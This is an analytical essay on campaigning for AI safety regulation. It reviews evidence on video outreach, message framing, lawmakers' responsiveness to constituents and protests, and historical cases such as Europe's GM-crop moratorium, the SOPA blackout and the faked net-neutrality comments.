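Even without quality scores, the figures for a successful video are impressive. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000, including staff time, on its video about *AI 2027*. The video received 8.9 million views of about ten minutes each, or around 700 minutes per dollar, at 1.4 cents per view. View counts don't show how many people changed their minds, so they can't be used alone to calculate the cost of each lasting change. That cost would be about $14 if one view in a thousand had this effect, and $1,400 if one in a hundred thousand did.

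*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. People who pay attention to the arguments may not believe them either. Green, who took ControlAI's sponsorship and has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he still leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

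### Whether to lead with extinction

Framing means emphasizing one aspect of an issue, such as AI's effect on jobs or children, or the risk of extinction. People who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about which aspect to emphasize first.

Trippenbach and colleagues would start with harms people already recognise. They argue that outrage over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later help control more dangerous systems. Besides their message test, they cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had produced no comparable rise.

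There is some evidence that worry about one harm spreads to others. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, negative messages that discussed only AI's environmental impact made people 29 points more pessimistic about that impact and about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general.

Jobs are also an effective topic in electoral messaging. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. These experiments measured support for a party, not support for AI safety rules. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) also objects that the example script tells voters AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a claim with no credible basis. Message tests measure persuasiveness, so false claims can score well.

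Campaigners who prefer to state the extinction risk plainly worry that a coalition built on other fears may accept remedies that do not reduce the main danger. The Blue Rose Research script, for example, promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. A government could deliver all of that while companies kept building superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about immediate harms could get no further than age limits or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity.

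Johanna found that the fearful article increased support for a pause the most, which is the best experimental evidence for speaking plainly about AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that talking about catastrophe doesn't necessarily make people care less about present harms. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, argues for plain speaking from personal experience. He tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. But people can be curious about the risk without wanting to write to Congress about it.

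The right message depends heavily on the campaign's goal. A campaign for safety tests and incident reports can reasonably lead with concerns about jobs or children, because people who fear different things can support the same rule. But a campaign to prohibit superintelligence will have to explain the danger of extinction at some point, since a worker worried about her job has little reason to prefer a ban to generous compensation.

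Engagious combined the two approaches in one script. The script began with jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident and then catastrophe, and ended with specific rules. It appealed to both conservatives and liberals. The firm did not test the same material with extinction first, so it is unclear whether the order made any difference.

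## Studies of whether lawmakers respond to citizens

Persuading people to call a legislator or join a march helps a campaign only if lawmakers respond. Political scientists have studied whether they do by comparing public opinion with policy across many issues, randomly choosing which legislators hear from constituents, and using chance events such as rain to estimate the effects of protests. The best-known studies are American, and none is about AI.

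### Whose opinions policy follows

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) cites research showing that US federal policy agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time, and that when opinion changed, policy moved in the same direction about as often. Using data from 1935 to 1979, Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that lawmakers always respond.

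A match between policy and public opinion does not prove that citizens influenced lawmakers. If wealthy people or business groups want the same things as most citizens, lawmakers could listen only to those people or groups and the majority would still get its way.

Gilens and Page tried to separate the influence of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th income percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against each change, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

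They then ran a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay the same:

chance of policy change = a + b₁M + b₂A + b₃G

M is support among middle-income people, A is support among the affluent, and G is the balance of interest groups for and against. In effect, the method compares proposals that have the same A and G but different M. If the proposals that middle-income people preferred are no more likely to pass, b₁ will be close to zero.

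| Whose preferences | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each group seemed influential when considered alone, but the influence of middle-income people almost vanished when the other two groups were held constant. A proposal had about a 30 percent chance of passing whether few or many middle-income people supported it. Its chance was 18 percent when 20 percent of affluent people supported it and 45 percent when 80 percent did. Several news outlets concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page did not use that label.

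### Why the result is weaker than it looks

The main problem is that middle-income and affluent Americans want nearly the same things. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 89.6 percent. With so few disagreements, a regression can easily attribute one group's influence to the other.

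Bashir (2015) tested how far off the method's estimates could be by simulating data in which he set each group's true influence. When he gave middle-income people a coefficient of 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method estimated it as essentially zero in more than 20 percent of trials. These extreme errors disappeared when he made the two groups' preferences less similar.

Another approach is to count which group won when the two disagreed. Of the 185 disagreements that Branham and colleagues found, the affluent won 98 and the middle won 87, a difference small enough to be chance. But most proposals fail, so a group can win often just by opposing change, and 67 of the middle's 87 wins were proposals that failed. When one group wanted a change and the other opposed it, the middle got its change 26 percent of the time and the affluent got theirs 37 percent of the time. These percentages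 are more relevant to a campaign for a new law than the nearly even split in total wins.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a different problem in Gilens's earlier work. Because income groups tend to have similar views, Gilens had looked only at proposals where support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 percentage points. Compared with the proposals that the poor liked more, those that the affluent liked more tended to have less support among the poor but were more likely to pass at any given level of support. Within each of these two sets, proposals with more support among the poor passed more often. Combining the sets made it look as though support among the poor had no effect, an example of Simpson's paradox.

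To see how much this mattered, Enns simulated a government that gave the poor and the affluent equal influence. On the simulated data, Gilens's method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as those Gilens had found in the real data (0.02 and 0.46).

This doesn't show that the affluent and the poor have equal influence. When Enns simulated a government that responded only to the affluent, his corrected method still showed a response to the poor, because the two groups' preferences were so similar. He concludes that these data cannot show which income group lawmakers follow. When he treated the public as a single group, public opinion and interest groups both predicted policy, and the estimates for the public and for business groups did not differ significantly.

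On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns how much this changes the political conclusion, given that proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns replied that this pattern may not benefit the affluent at all. His paper gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut $700 million from Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Only 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported it, so a higher chance of passing would have gone against what most of the affluent wanted. Gelman and Enns agree that the surveys provide little information about the truly rich.

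The surveys also end in 2002, before *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that made it easier for rich people to finance political campaigns. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) found that legislators' votes became more responsive to the wealthy after the decision.

The claim that ordinary citizens have no influence therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The evidence that organised interests have influence is stronger, because their positions were almost unrelated to average citizens' preferences, which makes the effects of the two easier to separate. Gilens and Page estimated that a proposal had a 16 percent chance of passing when five powerful groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, compared with 47 percent when interest groups strongly favoured it. This influence could be a serious obstacle to campaigns for rules that AI companies oppose.

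### Calls, emails and district polls

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole ran in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, so that the legislators' votes could be compared fairly. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it, then immediately connected those who agreed to the legislator's phone line.

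Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls had no greater effect, perhaps because state legislators hear so little about most bills that even a few calls stand out. Bergan and Cole also detected no difference in the effect between the parties or between safe and competitive districts. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the experiment could easily have missed such differences, and the true average effect could be well above or below 11 points.

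Bergan had previously tested emails supporting a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of the evidence on contacting legislators, reports that each legislator in the treatment group received about three emails. It gives the effect as 20 percentage points in the main text and 12 in a footnote. Either would be large for three emails, although a few emails may matter more in New Hampshire because each legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so a similar campaign would probably have a smaller effect.

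Legislators may also change their votes when they learn what their constituents think, even if nobody pressures them. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. This suggests that some legislators vote against public opinion because they don't know what it is. Polling a legislator's district could therefore help a campaign, but only if the campaign's position is popular there.

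Professional lobbyists did less well in a similar test. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions. An earlier version of the paper, *Limits of Lobbying*, reports that the same information did influence legislators when a member of the legislative staff provided it. Legislators may have been wary of the lobbyists rather than uninterested in the information.

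*Writing Your Representatives* notes that only three lobbyists took part and that they met legislators only once or twice, while lobbyists normally build relationships over years. So the experiments are weak evidence about what a group such as ControlAI can achieve through its meetings with lawmakers.

In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, Smith (2015) found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, argues that contacts from constituents may matter more. But he didn't assign those contacts at random, and people may be more likely to call about bills that already have a good chance of passing.

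All the experiments on contacting legislators involved state legislatures and particular bills, so it is hard to tell how well the results apply to Congress. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress (with a 90 percent range of 810,000 to 17 million). The calculation uses an average effect per message from the experiments and adjusts for population and the greater attention Congress receives. But if extra calls made no difference in Michigan, an average effect per message is a poor basis for predicting the effect of millions.

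Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so a few more would be easy to miss. Bergan also expects calls to be less effective when an issue is well publicised and divides the parties. An obscure state bill on AI resembles the bills in these experiments much more than a national moratorium does.

### What rain reveals about protests

Protests are often largest where their cause is already popular, so comparing places with large and small protests can make protesting look more effective than it is. The same problem applies to the AI protests of 2026. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) used rainfall to avoid this problem.

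They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, which held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. Their reasoning had four steps:

1. Rain kept some people at home, so rallies were smaller in places where it rained.
2. Some places are usually wetter than others, so the researchers compared counties with a similar usual chance of rain. Whether it rained in a particular county that day was then close to random.
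3. They compared what happened afterwards. Where the weather had been good, the local movement became stronger, more people supported Tea Party positions, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections.
4. One day of rain should not affect an election 18 months later except by changing the rallies. The researchers therefore attributed the later differences to attendance.

Researchers estimated that each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote. If the estimate is right, the rallies must have influenced other people too, since a protester has only one vote. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

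The fourth step is the most vulnerable. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, a review of research that uses weather in this way, identifies 194 ways the reasoning could fail across such studies. Rain also tends to fall on many neighbouring counties at once, so hundreds of counties provide fewer independent comparisons than they seem to. The Tea Party also had allies in a major party and sympathetic television coverage, and a movement without them might gain much less from a large rally.

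### Violent and radical tactics

The effect of a protest can also depend on how protesters behave. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, led newspapers and members of Congress to pay more attention to civil rights. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in nearby counties. Violence by protesters shifted attention to crime and public order.

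Wasow also used rain to study the riots that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, since people are less likely to riot in the rain. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent and probably decided that year's presidential election. The range is wide, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the claim about the election.

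Violence does not always have this effect. In *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that local support for spending on public schools increased. Many of these voters lived near the riot and may have seen it as a response to real grievances, while the white voters in Wasow's study were spread across the country.

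In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that used them. But in two later experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement by making it seem more reasonable in comparison.

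A radical group could therefore harm its own reputation while helping its more moderate allies. But these experiments measured people's opinions soon after they read about a group, and did not test whether the contrast lasts or affects lawmakers. Outside an experiment, people may also not tell the groups apart.

### When lawmakers are most likely to respond

Several conditions seem to make public pressure more effective. Researchers have measured some of them, but others are only inferences from the kinds of campaigns that happened to be studied.

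| Condition | Evidence | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is salient | Page and Shapiro found that policy followed opinion more closely on salient issues | Measured, but not in an experiment |
| Organised opposition is weak | Gilens and Page found that proposals passed less often when interest groups opposed them | Measured, but not in an experiment |
| Legislators are unsure what constituents think | District polls changed votes in New Mexico | Partly measured, in one experiment |
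| The request is clear | The calls in Michigan asked for support for a named bill | Inferred |
| A vote is coming soon | The Michigan campaign took place before a vote on the bill | Inferred |

No experiment described here tested whether a clear request works better than a vague one, or whether a call works better before a vote than when no bill is pending. Both are still plausible, because a legislator can easily agree with a general worry about AI without doing anything.

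Public attention can both help and hinder a campaign. A few calls may be all that a legislator hears from constituents about an obscure bill. Those calls are easier to ignore when the issue is prominent, but voters are also more likely to punish a legislator who defies them. A campaign about AI could attract enough publicity to alarm the industry but not enough to change how people vote.

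## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

In the late 1990s, campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops beat a rich and confident industry in Europe but mostly lost to the same companies in the United States. GM crops contain genes that scientists have altered or inserted in a laboratory, usually so that the plant survives weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. By 2006, almost 90 percent of the American soya crop was GM. In Europe, GM crops grew on about 0.1 percent of farmland (Stephan, 2012, *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*).

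The United States also had a protest movement. Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, point out that opposition to GM crops began there some thirty years earlier, although many people assume European food scares created it. Europe and the United States therefore shared the technology, the companies and much of the movement, but their food cultures, industries and political systems differed.

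### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

From 1990, European rules treated GM crops as a separate category. Any crop made by genetic engineering faced extra requirements, regardless of what had been changed in the plant.

The earliest products caused little controversy. In the summer of 1996, tins of tomato paste from the British company Zeneca, clearly labelled as genetically altered, outsold their competitors. But the American company Monsanto soon began shipping GM soya to Europe and refused to label it, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. In March 1996 the British government had also admitted that mad cow disease, or BSE, had probably passed to humans, after years of assuring people that beef was safe. Although BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, this reversal gave people a reason to doubt officials who called a new food safe.

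Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports. Over the next three years, opposition to GM food rose in all 16 countries for which *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) gives figures from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Figures for eight of these countries are below.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
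| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | +26 |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| France | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |

Regulators in any member state could object to a company's application or ask for more data. Regulators in Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were willing to do so, and campaigners gave them scientific papers and put them in touch with critical scientists. An activist interviewed for Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, the best-known history of the conflict, recalled that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy" and easy to criticise. In 1998 the number of requests brought the approval system to a halt.

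In March 1998 Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Within about a year, nearly every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe had followed. The French government, which had still supported biotechnology in 1997, pushed in 1999 for the EU to suspend all new approvals, and the British government also retreated from its earlier support.

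The result was a de facto moratorium. No law created it, so accounts disagree about when it began. Hanrahan (2007), an analyst for the US Congress, dates it from 1998 to May 2004, when the EU approved a GM maize. By then the EU had adopted strict rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients through the food chain.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against the EU on all the major issues in 2006. According to the WTO summary reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), several countries' own bans on particular GM products were not based on adequate risk assessments. The ruling changed little on European farms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried and failed to make governments lift their bans.

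In 2015 the EU stopped trying to impose a common policy on growing GM crops. A new law let each country ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that the crop was dangerous. More than half of the member states used the law that year.

### Why supermarkets gave way

Food companies depend on their buyers, so pressure on a supermarket moves back along the supply chain to food processors, grain traders, farmers and seed companies. European supermarkets were well placed to pass this pressure on because two decades of mergers had left a few large chains that competed fiercely, often on the perceived quality of their food. According to Mohorčich, Schurman and Munro describe the chains' position as "both very powerful and very vulnerable".

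Supermarkets also gained very little from keeping GM ingredients. The crops mainly lowered farmers' costs, shoppers noticed no improvement in taste or price, and other suppliers could provide unmodified ingredients. Once the supermarket chain Iceland had dropped GM ingredients, each remaining chain risked becoming the last one selling them, much as each new rioter in Granovetter's model of a crowd makes it easier for the next person to join. Farmers outside Europe then avoided GM seed because they feared losing European customers.

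Several governments had imposed national bans in 1997, and approvals were already stalling by the time most supermarket chains acted, so the chains did not start the political conflict. But their decisions showed politicians that companies with money at stake believed public opposition was serious. They also meant that lifting the moratorium would not restore the market.

American campaigners won some similar victories. Restaurant chains and caterers worried about campaigns against GM french fries, and farmers stopped growing GM potatoes. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz dropped GM ingredients in 1999, and pressure helped keep a weedkiller-resistant wheat off the market. These were mostly foods that people eat directly, sold under brands they know. Campaigners had much less success with soybean oil and corn syrup, which reach shoppers as minor ingredients in thousands of products. American retailers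 were also less concentrated than processors and grain handlers, so they had less power to demand separate supplies.

Schurman and Munro (2009) argue in *Targeting capital* that this difference in industry structure is a large part of why similar movements closed the British market but barely affected the American one. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, found that protest could also work inside a company, by weakening the executives who championed biotechnology and making investment look riskier. Some firms shifted money away from biotechnology projects in Germany, while others reacted differently to the same uncertainty.

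### Why American campaigners won less

American regulators judged the finished product rather than the method used to make it. Three existing agencies shared the work, and a company often only had to notify them before releasing a crop. After approval, the agencies treated the crop as equivalent to its unmodified relatives. State governments had little say in these federal decisions, so no state held up applications the way Austria and Denmark did.

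Farmers also adopted the crops quickly. Worldwide, the area planted with GM crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, with much of the growth in the United States. By around 2001, when the campaign was strongest, a ban would have disrupted a large part of American farming.

The American public was less hostile too. The share who said they would be less likely to buy food modified to resist insects rose only from 23 percent in 1997 to 27 percent in 1999. When pollsters asked open questions about food labels, only 1 to 2 percent of Americans named unlabelled GM products as a top concern, according to Stephan.

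The campaign's main national victory was a compromise law on labelling. Vermont's requirement to label GM food took effect in July 2016. Later that month, a federal law replaced it with a national standard that let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with their phones. Food companies had wanted a single national rule that would override state laws. Campaigners had put labelling on the agenda, but the industry heavily influenced the content of the law.

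### Food scares, trade, institutions and media

BSE is the most popular explanation for Europe's reaction, but it probably explains less than people think. The 1996 Eurobarometer survey took place in October and November, more than six months after the British announcement, and the sharp rise in opposition came after the survey. BSE could still have made people more receptive to later warnings, but surveys had found widespread unease before the crisis. The United States had a scare over an actual GM crop in 2000, when StarLink, a maize approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells, but the public soon lost interest.

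Some economists suspect that the restrictions were a form of trade protection, shielding European farmers from cheap imports and European chemical companies from American seeds that needed less pesticide. Stephan finds little evidence that either group pushed for the rules. Big European biotechnology companies lost their home market, and some closed or moved research sites. Most farmers' organisations turned against GM crops only after consumers did. French farmers and their government had at first expected the technology to make them more competitive. Trade protection may still have made the restrictions easier to keep, since few European farmers needed GM crops to survive.

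Regulatory institutions matter more, because Europe regulated GM products as a separate category and offered many opportunities to object. This made a halt possible. But the rules dated from 1990 and companies had won approvals under them, so the rules alone cannot explain why approvals stopped in 1998. Politics had also changed. The Greens joined the French government in 1997, which gave campaigners allies in one of the countries that changed sides.

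The media's role is harder to judge. George Gaskell, who studied the Eurobarometer results, found that press coverage of GM food grew more in Europe than in the United States before European attitudes worsened, although European coverage was not reliably more negative. He suggested that a large amount of coverage in itself turns people against a controversial technology. But newspapers also write more about subjects that already worry their readers, and Mohorčich doubts that coverage would have this effect if it were overwhelmingly favourable.

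Stephan prefers a cultural explanation. Many Europeans see farming and food as part of their national identity, so GM crops offended them for reasons that safety studies could not address. This explanation fits France and Italy well, but Stephan acknowledges that it fits Spain and Portugal poorly, because both have strong food traditions and neither had much public debate about GM crops.

Judged by timing, comparison and rival causes, the European campaign probably made a large difference, but only because conditions were unusually favorable. It explains little of the caution in Austria and Denmark, where most people already opposed GM food in 1996. It explains more of the supermarkets' decisions and the reversals in Britain and France, where opinion moved about 20 points. Without the campaign, Europe would probably still have approved GM crops more slowly than the United States, but many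 more GM ingredients would have stayed on European shelves.

### The costs and the campaigners' reply

The moratorium reportedly cost American maize growers about $300 million a year in lost exports, according to Hanrahan. Critics consider the effect on poorer countries more serious. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records that the United States said in the WTO case that the moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research. The United States had an interest in protecting its exports, but Schurman and Munro also found that European fears spread to countries that depended on selling food to Europe.

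Research has given little support to the safety fears. A 2010 review by the European Commission's own research department concluded that GM organisms are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. A campaign can evidently succeed even when it is wrong about the danger, so its success is not evidence that its warnings were sound.

The EU replied at the WTO that it had a right to assess risks carefully before allowing a product on the market. Campaigners add that people should be able to choose what they eat, that organic farmers need protection from stray GM pollen, and that patents give a few companies too much control over seeds. None of these arguments depends on GM food being harmful to eat. In European focus groups, moral objections seem to have been more common than talk of risk, so proof of safety would have left many opponents unsatisfied.

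### The new law of 2026

Europe has restricted the older GM crops for more than 25 years, but campaigners have failed to keep the same restrictions on most newer ones. Breeders can use new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, to make small changes at chosen points in a plant's DNA. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the old rules covered plants made this way. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026. They entered into force on July 16 but will not apply until July 17, 2028.

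The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two categories the law creates. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the GM rules. Their seed bags will need labels, but food made from them will not. Plants with more complex changes, and any plant engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, will remain under the GM rules, and countries may still ban their cultivation. Weedkiller tolerance and insecticide production were the main features of the crops that Europeans rejected in the 1990s, so the law largely preserves what the campaign originally won.

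Much of the food industry has changed sides. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and agricultural co-operatives, calling the law a "landmark decision". Producers who sell food as GM-free object to the loss of labels and tracing. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and a group that includes German organic plant breeders have each asked the EU's courts to overturn the law. GMWatch's *Review 606*, a campaigners' newsletter, acknowledges that the industry has gained ground in recent years but notes that the restrictions on older GM crops remain.

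### What the case suggests about pausing AI

People who want to pause AI development often cite this history. Within about three years, and without enormous marches, campaigners stopped a profitable technology that governments and investors had backed and that had not caused a disaster. Some advocates conclude that AI campaigners should build organisations now so they are ready when an unexpected event alarms the public. Others recommend directing anger at particular companies, as campaigners did with Monsanto, rather than quoting probabilities of extinction.

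The analogy with AI is weakest on approval before sale, where the European campaign was strongest. A GM crop couldn't be sold until it was approved, so campaigners got what they wanted if a government simply delayed. AI companies can generally train and release a model without permission, so government delay helps them. Data centres are a partial exception because they usually need local permits.

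AI also has no obvious equivalent of the supermarket. The supermarket chain Iceland could replace modified soya with ordinary soya without its customers tasting a difference. A company that gives up AI loses a tool its staff may value and cannot buy an AI-free version that does the same work. Pressure on buyers might persuade AI companies to adopt particular safeguards, but it seems unlikely to make them stop building more powerful systems.

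Europeans could also get most of what they wanted even as other countries planted more GM crops. The global area of these crops roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004, but European supermarkets kept GM ingredients out of their products. A European ban on superintelligence, however, would not protect Europeans from a system built in California or China. Governments also see AI as a source of military and economic power, which makes a unilateral halt to AI development much harder to accept than a halt to new GM crops.

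Some advocates argue that the United States could impose a pause on AI development largely by itself, because its companies lead the field and it has great influence over the supply of advanced chips. Campaigners would then have to win in the United States, where the movement against GM crops achieved least.

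## Two internet campaigns: SOPA and net neutrality

While the campaign against GM crops put much of its pressure on supermarkets, two American campaigns about the internet pressured officials directly, with opposite results. In January 2012, internet users helped stop two anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Nearly everyone who wrote an original comment seems to have opposed the plan, but the FCC went ahead with it.

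### The blackout of January 18, 2012

Film studios and record companies wanted the two bills because American courts could not reach pirate websites run from abroad. The bills would have let the Justice Department ask a court to order internet providers to block such a site, search engines to remove links to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. Copyright holders could have sought some of these orders themselves. Critics objected that a site full of lawful posts could lose its income because of a few users, and that interfering with the internet's address system would make it less secure.

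PIPA had passed its Senate committee unanimously in May 2011, and the full Senate was due to vote on it on January 24, 2012. Six days before the scheduled vote, the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for 24 hours, and Google linked to a petition from its home page. According to Ars Technica (2012), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that the protest page reached 162 million people and that more than 8 million Americans looked up how to contact their members of Congress. The number of people was probably smaller, because the Ars Technica headline described the 162 million as page views.

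Nobody knows how many people then got in touch. Intellectual Property Watch (2012) reported the organisers' early count of 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls, while a Google infographic reproduced by the blog viz. gave a figure of 887,000 calls. AListDaily's lower figure of 350,000 emails covers only those sent through two campaign sites.

The change in Congress is better documented. According to figures collected by the digital rights group EFF, 80 members publicly supported the bills and 31 opposed them the day before the blackout. The day after, 65 supported them and 101 opposed them. Nineteen senators came out against PIPA in a single day, including seven who had co-sponsored it. On January 20 the leaders responsible for the bills shelved both, and neither reached a floor vote.

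The bills were already in some trouble: in the week before the blackout, their main sponsors had offered to drop the provision to block site addresses, which the White House had also criticised. Without the blackout, Congress might have passed a weaker version or taken longer to decide. But no other event that week explains why 70 more members declared their opposition almost overnight.

### Citizens or internet companies

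The main evidence that the campaign against SOPA came from the bottom up is in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* by Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), who mapped 9,757 online stories about the bills and an earlier version of them, published between September 2010 and January 2012. They found that small technology news sites, non-profits and individuals informed the public, and that traditional media then amplified their work. Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) took the same view, but said that many commentators in Washington gave the credit to Google or Wikipedia.

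The study is good evidence of who built the opposition but weaker evidence of what changed senators' minds, because it maps news stories and leaves out private lobbying.

The small sites and Google's lobbyists had criticised the bills for months without stopping them. Opposition in Congress more than tripled only when the largest sites urged their visitors to call their representatives. Stopping the bills probably took both citizens and companies. Wikipedia is hard to count as a company, since a non-profit runs it and its volunteer editors chose to hold the blackout. Campaigners for AI rules are unlikely to get comparable help from the largest AI companies, some of which spend money on elections to oppose strict rules.

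### Twenty-two million comments

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers such as Comcast and AT&T from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for faster delivery. Supporters fear that established companies would buy "fast lanes" that start-ups could not afford, while providers argue that the rules discourage investment in networks. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015, under President Obama. After President Trump took office in 2017, its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them, and the agency invited the public to comment online.

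*Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) found that only 6 percent of the comments were unique. Nearly 17,000 gave the author's name as "Net Neutrality". The FCC's site was supposed to check email addresses, but only 3 percent of the comments had definitely gone through that check.

Repetition alone does not prove fraud. The most common comment, which appeared 2.8 million times, came from a form on a campaign website, and people who sign a form letter may agree with it. On July 19, 475,482 comments arrived within one second, which could have been a campaign group uploading real signatures in bulk or someone submitting invented ones.

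The New York Attorney General spent years investigating which comments were fraudulent, and her 2021 report concluded that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). About 8.5 million of these supported repeal and came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Slightly more than half of the fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million.

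Astroturfing is presenting paid or fabricated activity as spontaneous citizen support. The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, according to passages of the report quoted in Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. The group planned to recruit real supporters by placing the request for support next to offers of rewards, such as discounted children's films, in exchange for personal details.

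The work passed through a chain of contractors, and nearly all of the firms at the end of the chain fabricated the responses. One advertising company claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of their names from records hackers had stolen and put online, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Another comment used the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

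The Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. She found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. Six contractors agreed, in 2021 and 2023, to pay a total of about $5 million. Several had done similar work elsewhere. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that one, LCX, fabricated responses that were used for about 900,000 comments to two federal agencies on other subjects.

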